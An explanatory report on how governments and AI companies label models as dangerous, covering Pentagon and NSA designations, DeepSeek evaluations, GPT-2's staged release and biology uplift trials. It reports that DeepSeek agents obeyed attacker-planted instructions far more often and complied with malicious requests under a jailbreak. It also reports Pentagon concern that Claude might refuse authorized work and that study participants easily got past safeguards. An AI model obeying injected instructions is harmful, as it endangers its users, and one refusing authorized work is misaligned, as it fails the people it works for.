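The main objection is that nobody outside the government can check the label. Developers cannot see the benchmark or contest the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the concern in June that researchers also lose information they could have used to improve their own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stricter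 rules, objects that only AI companies know what is in a framework meant to protect the public from them.

De Mooy, one of the critics, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that under US export rules for encryption, the government long published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. The two sides therefore disagree over whether to publish the kinds of ability that lead to a designation, the level required and the outcomes. It is hard to see what an adversary would gain from these. If the NSA announced that it had designated a model because the model could attack defended networks without human help, it would reveal no more than OpenAI revealed about Astra in September.

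Secrecy about outcomes also prevents anyone from measuring how often the NSA is wrong. Outsiders can test how well a model hacks once a company releases it, but to count false alarms and misses, they need to know which models the NSA designated and at what threshold. Although VandeHei found it unclear why the administration keeps the reviews so quiet, he thought its handling of the encryption problem showed "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right, but the public has no record of past designations to show whether the NSA's judgment is usually good.

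### The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known label for an AI company, the supply chain risk label it gave Anthropic, grew out of a contract dispute rather than a test of any model. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

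Trump and Hegseth publicly designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the next day. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One covers the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the other, a 2018 law, covers the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a separate court, and the courts disagreed.

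In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in late August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government required every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the government's record supporting these actions "slim". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found no meaningful threat to national security and held that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

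On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the purchasing law by two votes to one. The majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national-security work the Pentagon considered authorized under its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. It remains designated a supply chain risk under the purchasing law, although it won its case over the other designation.

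The Pentagon's fear, as Katsas described it, was that Claude might refuse to do something. This is almost the opposite of a dangerous-capability warning like OpenAI's, which concerned what Astra could do. The government's other arguments also concerned the supplier. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, lists distrust of the company and concern about undisclosed guardrails, or hidden limits on what the model will do. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supports the designation for a similar reason. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military cannot plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a reasonable concern for a buyer. Evidence that Anthropic had secretly changed a model to block authorized work would support it, but a hacking benchmark would neither support nor refute it.

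Parts of the same government kept using Anthropic's models. In April 2026 the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview while the department's leaders insisted the company was a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, described two experimental uses: testing the defenses of US military networks, and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The June export controls then disrupted this work. Some NSA analysts lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5 (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026), until the administration lifted the restrictions.

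The NSA's use of Mythos weakens the claim that Anthropic's products were too risky for national-security work, but does not contradict it. The NSA had negotiated exceptions with Anthropic and was experimenting, and an agency can try out a tool that it would not want the whole military to depend on. Still, the episode shows that officials thought the model valuable enough to work around their own department's designation. The "national-security risk" label did not mean that Claude was unusually dangerous, nor did officials see the model that way.

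### The warnings about DeepSeek

Congressional warnings about the Chinese company DeepSeek also rested mostly on who had made the model. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to ban its app from government devices. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called the company a profound threat to US security. The committee alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted its answers to suit the Communist Party, had probably copied American models by training on their output, and used advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls.

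None of those four allegations is about a dangerous capability. The closest, about copying, concerns how DeepSeek acquired its abilities, not how dangerous they are.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. On capability alone, there was less reason to designate DeepSeek's models as dangerous than to designate their American competitors.

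DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker, however. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This gap matters less than it appears to, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and users can remove the safeguards anyway. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) were also 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. This endangers DeepSeek's users, since a hijacked agent might send out its owner's passwords.

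CAISI's results support one of the committee's four allegations. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The tests could not settle the other three allegations. Benchmarks don't measure where an app stores its users' data or how a company obtained its chips. The committee may have been right about both, and if the app sends user data to China, a government would have good reason to keep it off official phones even if the model were harmless. But that concern applies much less to a copy of the model running on an American company's servers, which need not send anything to China.

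CAISI later tested newer Chinese models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, trailed the leading American models, and in May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind them. Because these results were public, readers could compare them with the political warnings. That became harder in June, when the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. The August framework then left out open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. Neither program is set up to inform the public if Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview.

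### The cryptography request

On December 3, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The request applied to a line of research and named no model. The agency had reportedly made it weeks earlier, and wanted any further work confined to a small team that worked closely with the NSA. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report at the time.

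VandeHei added that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. He wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI.

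Anthropic and OpenAI replied in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

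The companies also defended continuing the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If they are years away, a pause would postpone discoveries that could be stolen, and the NSA's reported request would make more sense. Outsiders don't know how close the rivals are, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

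Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Because these details were missing, rumors spread that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the findings. He advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that protect most web traffic and online banking, could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

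The actions of the companies and agencies are better evidence than these descriptions. On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say these methods do not share the weaknesses. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies urged the same move that day. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. Replacing encryption across a large company is expensive and disrupts other work, so they probably believe the danger is real, though both were already planning to switch because of quantum computers. Cryptographers cannot check the claim until someone publishes the mathematics, which would be safest once most organizations have moved to the new methods.

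## Evidence from a withheld model: GPT-2 in 2019 and after

In February 2019, OpenAI gave a warning about GPT-2, a model that writes text. It withheld the full model for nine months because it feared misuse, then let anyone download it. Outsiders can't yet check the warning about cryptography, but they have had seven years to check this one. GPT-2 is the oldest case in which people can compare a company's warning with a long record of what happened after release.

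### What OpenAI claimed and withheld

GPT-2 worked by predicting the next word. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

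In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed four it could imagine: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It did not call the model "too dangerous to release", and it reported no trial in which anyone used the model for these purposes. OpenAI called its release decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". By the standards of later labels, this was a tentative, precautionary designation.

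The stronger wording came from the press. The next day, *The Independent* ran a story titled "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators" (Cockburn, 2019). The headline credited OpenAI with a claim it had not made. OpenAI was partly to blame. According to the technology site The Next Web, it had sent selected journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they did not know the model to be dangerous but weren't completely sure it was safe. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew.

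OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

### The staged release

OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again after six months, but it released a larger version after three. It called this approach staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and studies the effects of each before publishing the next. The table gives model sizes in parameters, another word for weights.

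| Date | Size | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Larger versions might help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Partners had begun studying misuse, and other groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 5, 2019 | 1.5 billion | The last step added little credibility, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

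In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it said it might change its plan to publish the full model if people misused that version or a research partner found something worrying.

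### Credibility, detection and misuse

The Cornell researchers found that people often believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked which GPT-2 samples the readers saw, to imitate how a disinformation operation would work, so unselected samples would probably have been judged credible less often.

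In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI wrote that the small second gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

That reasoning has a common weakness: it compares a model only with the one before it. The 774-million-parameter model was already public by November, so the comparison measured only the small gain from the last release, not the total gain since February. The difference between the 355-million-parameter and full models was also modest, at 0.84 points, but the survey results OpenAI published in November left out the smallest model.

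Detecting the model's text went less well. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for practical use, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. Fine-tuning the language model, which means training it further on new material, made its text even harder to detect. In November OpenAI published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use on its own.

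An example shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from a model, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and generated text. It would flag 95 of the generated posts, but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 generated posts and only 10 human ones.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had, or that they would gain much over writing the propaganda themselves.

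OpenAI also looked for real misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This finding is weaker because detection was poor, so a competent group could have posted generated text unnoticed. A clumsy or very large campaign would have been harder to miss.

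The findings in OpenAI's follow-up posts do not measure uplift. Credibility scores can't show it, because people could already write believable lies without GPT-2. Researchers would have had to compare how much usable material two groups of propagandists, one with GPT-2 and one without, produced for the same money.

### Replications and the full release

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size version, and some had deliberately held back. The AI company Hugging Face also adopted staged releases, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that had built a similar model called GROVER.

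Connor Leahy independently trained a model of the same size and also decided against releasing it. His model turned out to be much weaker. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* reports an error measure of 43.79 on one standard set of texts, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2 (lower is better). Leahy had used at least as much computing hardware as OpenAI and blamed differences in his training setup, so OpenAI's decision to keep its training code private may have slowed some people down.

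Withholding GPT-2 didn't stop others from building a similar model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience in language modeling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. Google provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000. The team published the model between OpenAI's August and November releases. They argued that an "overwhelming number" of people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best tools for recognizing generated text.

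OpenAI's delay thus kept the public from getting full-size versions of GPT-2 for roughly six months. It probably did less to keep the capability from a government or a well-funded propaganda group, which could have hired people who knew more than the two students and easily paid the $50,000.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, when withholding it offered little further protection. Other developers had released larger language models since August, the full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already in circulation, and no serious misuse had come to light. OpenAI also wanted to help researchers detect GPT-2's output and to give other developers an example of a completed staged release. The Next Web reported the news in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), repeating the "too dangerous" phrase from February.

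### From $43,000 to $73

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run in 2019 cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The figure assumes 32 specialized chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, so it excludes salaries and failed attempts. In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced the full-size model in 24 hours for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). By January 2026 he could train a model of the same standard in about three hours for $73, about 1/600 of his estimate for the 2019 run. A few days later, the leaderboard for nanochat, his training project, listed a time of 2.76 hours.

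"The same standard" here means an average score at least as high as GPT-2's across 22 tests, including multiple-choice science questions. Nobody has checked whether readers find the $73 model's text as believable as GPT-2's. Some accounts put the cost at $20. One source of that figure, described in Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024), is a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI never withheld. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) gives about $20 for a full GPT-2-grade model, but only on spare cloud capacity that providers sell at a discount.

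These prices show that withholding GPT-2 could only have delayed others from getting a similar model. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, drew the same lesson five years later in *Import AI 375*, writing that "You cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade (Clark, 2024). His point applies to a fixed level of ability, since the newest models at any given time remain expensive to train. A dangerous capability can become cheap too, and would then be a bigger problem, so the prices don't prove that the 2019 warning was silly, as people sometimes claim they do.

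### A false alarm or an early warning

Many AI researchers thought in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2. Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known scientists, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made a fuller argument in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He argued that public awareness doesn't protect people from destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but does make them harder to fool with deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He therefore wanted OpenAI to publicize what GPT-2 could do and release the model.

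Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to misuse. In OpenAI's featured sample, a news story about talking unicorns, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He worried that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that AI research would suffer. But he accepted a short delay in releasing some deceptive technologies if the developer committed to a release date.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in The Gradient, defended OpenAI. It objected to the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The engineer Chip Huyen saw little use in staging the release of a model that others could easily replicate, but thought the staged release might set a useful precedent.

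In his retrospective, Clark conceded a good deal to the critics. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly much later, with much better systems, and with less serious effects than he had expected, at least up to 2024. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. He thought OpenAI had gone wrong by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, because few groups have that much skill and abuse spread only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone to use.

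Clark also regretted how little OpenAI had tested. The company had compared generated news with real news, which he thought had helped, but it had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. He also suspected that the slow release had backfired by provoking people to build and publish their own versions. The OpenGPT-2 team did so to show that OpenAI's strategy could not work. But Leahy and the GROVER team withheld their large models, so OpenAI's example seems to have encouraged some people to publish and others to hold back.

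The alarm over GPT-2 was probably false. The model could write believable text, which was part of what OpenAI feared, but no one has tied large-scale harm to it even though anyone has been able to use it since 2019. OpenAI did identify a real problem, though too early and in too weak a model, but that is a weaker reason for withholding GPT-2. A warning that some later model will cause harm is almost impossible to prove wrong if it gives no date or level of severity, and OpenAI could have made it while releasing GPT-2. Its better argument for the delay was that the field needed practice in handling risky models, which is safest to get with a model that turns out to be harmless.

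Clark concluded that people should be slower to build policy on imagined risks. By 2024 he had grown wary of proposals to license AI developers, partly because governments rarely give up powers. He stood by one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

The GPT-2 case came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasted OpenAI's worry about a model that wrote "passable text at best" with Anthropic's evidence that its model had found specific flaws in real software. The article still stated that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 too dangerous to release. People who suspect that such announcements double as publicity have an obvious precedent in GPT-2. The Decoder quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who agreed that calling a model too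 dangerous is "a great way to build buzz", but expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted.

The GPT-2 case is limited evidence for either side. It shows that a careful company can be wrong about how soon a harm will arrive, and that outsiders should ask what tests support a warning. But it is very little help in judging whether a hacking model made seven years later by another company is dangerous.

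### What one release can show

Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February 2019. An immediate release might have been just as harmless, in which case researchers went nine months without the model for no safety benefit. Or it might have set off a wave of automated spam before anyone had built detectors. The lack of apparent harm after the actual release is consistent with both possibilities.

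The warning may also have changed the outcome. If Zhang was right that deception works less well on people who expect it, the public gained some protection when millions of people read alarming headlines saying that machines could now write convincing fake news. No one measured whether readers became more skeptical.

The closest comparison to an earlier full release of GPT-2 is OpenGPT-2, which its makers published all at once and without OpenAI's consent. In November 2019, OpenAI reported that it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is only weak evidence that releasing GPT-2 earlier would have done little damage, because OpenGPT-2 had been public for less than three months and had received far less publicity than GPT-2. Anyone who wanted to generate fake news could also already download OpenAI's own 774-million-parameter model.

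## Evidence from human trials: biology help for novices

OpenAI published no measurement of how much GPT-2 helped people deceive others. For biology, the subject of AI companies' precautionary labels in mid-2025, researchers have compared how people perform with and without language models. The largest hands-on test was an eight-week laboratory trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in 2025. It found no significant benefit from using a model on its main measure, but a study of computer-based tasks found a large benefit.

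### Why benchmarks are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model usually completes alone. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score measures how well the model answers such questions, but a company worried about misuse needs to know what a person could do with the model's help. The person has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, which beginners may not know how to use.

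In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the model. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar on average, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the model. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would not show whether the model helps, because the two groups may also differ in skill or motivation. The group without the model serves as the baseline, which Anthropic argues should be the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

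*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are saturated and no longer informative. Some difficult tasks still separate newer models from older ones, and recent gains are concentrated in tasks that may matter for real-world risk. A human trial can test whether those gains help people in practice.

The first human studies dealt only with text. In 2023 Soice and colleagues at MIT had students without scientific training ask chatbots about causing a pandemic, but the study had no control group. In 2024 RAND and OpenAI each compared people planning biological attacks with and without a language model, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. OpenAI's 2024 study had used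 GPT-4, which was more than two years old by the time of the 2025 listing. Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people per group, who spent up to two days writing a plan that the consulting firm Deloitte graded. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were very small, short or both.

### How the Active Site trial worked

From June 26 to August 22, 2025, Active Site ran 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five came from science, engineering or mathematics, so they were probably better prepared than the average member of the public.

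All participants took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus models and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without safety classifiers, and could use several at once. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, for the internet-only group.

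Participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus cannot reproduce by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had an equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks, and they could not ask anyone for help. They could try each task as often as they liked.

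The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not pick a more favorable one later.

### Faster progress but no more completions

The table gives the main result, a success-rate ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62), and the rates for individual tasks. The task rates come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's account for general readers.

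| Task | Internet plus models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell growing came closest. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would appear about 6% of the time. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it leaves out people who dropped out, and because testing several tasks made it more likely that one would show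 a significant difference by chance.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also analyzed all five tasks together. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range if the assumptions of the analysis are right. The probability that models have a positive effect was about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this method after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, although other versions of the analysis gave similar combined estimates.

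The clearest sign of help was in the intermediate steps. The group with models fell behind at only one of the 22 steps, the final one in assembling DNA. For each task the researchers analyzed, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The group with models can stay ahead for several steps just because more of its members started the task. Getting more people started is still a benefit, and someone with more than eight weeks might be able to finish the task.

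### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without, so chance differences in how one or two participants did could have changed the main result. If two more people with models had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's 6.6%.

The researchers planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At those rates, a trial with about 150 participants would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the success rate observed without models, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

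The trial gives a better estimate of how often novices succeed than of how much models help them. A standard 95% interval for four successes among 77 people runs from about 2% to 13%, so it is very unlikely that mid-2025 models would have let a quarter of such people complete the work under these conditions. But the data are also compatible with true success rates of 9% with models and 4% without, which would mean that models more than doubled a small chance of success. That increase could matter if thousands of people attempted something dangerous.

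Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do each one separately, whereas an attacker would need to obtain everything and make the steps work together. But an attacker could spend more than 156 hours, ask people for help under a false pretext and be far more motivated. The net effect of these differences on the uplift estimate is unclear.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped. However, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so just using the models more might not have changed the results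 much.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks ("in silico" means done on a computer). Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks either with models or without them.

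Novices with models were over 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet, a large gain by a factor of roughly three and a half. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard practical questions, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better than novices with models on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3%.

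Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. Some novices evidently replaced or altered correct answers from the models. The models' high scores also help explain the large gain on this kind of test, because a novice can improve a lot by copying the model's answer without understanding it.

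The exception was a long virology task on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that was not significant. The researchers gave everyone a scientific paper that described the underlying method, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

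Unlike participants in the laboratory trial, these participants used models with their usual safeguards. Even so, 89.6% of those with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is worrying for the models as a group, but it is little evidence about the new protections on Claude Opus 4, because that model became available halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it.

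### Why the results differ

Tacit knowledge is probably part of the explanation, and working scientists have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. However, models seemed to help most with growing cells, which biologists had expected to depend heavily on manual skill. They helped least with assembling DNA, part of which people can work out on a computer.

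Part of the reason is the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts. Active Site's researchers originally counted 56 people with models as having asked for the right DNA, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Of the 29 who used the right pieces and method, 41% succeeded, though this group may have been unusually able.

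The two studies also had very different baselines. People without models answered only about 5% of the computer-based questions correctly, but 55% of people without models managed to grow cells in the laboratory, where they had weeks to watch videos and try again. Even a perfect assistant could not have doubled that success rate. When good instructions are already online, a model can answer questions about a task well and still provide little uplift. The virology task fits this explanation, because the models' advantage disappeared once everyone had a good source to work from.

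A partly reliable adviser is also more useful on a test than in a laboratory, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next, whereas a wrong choice early in a laboratory project can waste days of later work. Someone who answers four times as many test questions correctly may still make a critical mistake in the laboratory.

Both results can be true because mid-2025 models gave novices much better answers, but this did not help them finish many more projects in eight weeks. A label based on the computer-based study would exaggerate what novices could make, though looking only at the nine completions would understate what they could find out.

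### Forecasters expected more

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares expert opinion with the result of the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result. The table gives median forecasts for how many people would complete all three core tasks.

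| Forecasters | Internet alone | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster overestimated how well novices would do both with and without models, but the overestimate was much larger for novices with models. The virologists were most wrong about the baseline, expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. Their forecasts imply that models would increase the success rate by only about a third. The superforecasters better judged how hard the work would be, but expected models to double the success rate. Both groups of forecasters were small, so some of the differences between them may be noise.

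The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. Sixty-five of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a sensible reaction to one trial with few completions, and an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. But the forecasters' median estimate for the outbreak rose to 0.7% when the researchers asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without.

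### What the trial implies for the 2025 labels

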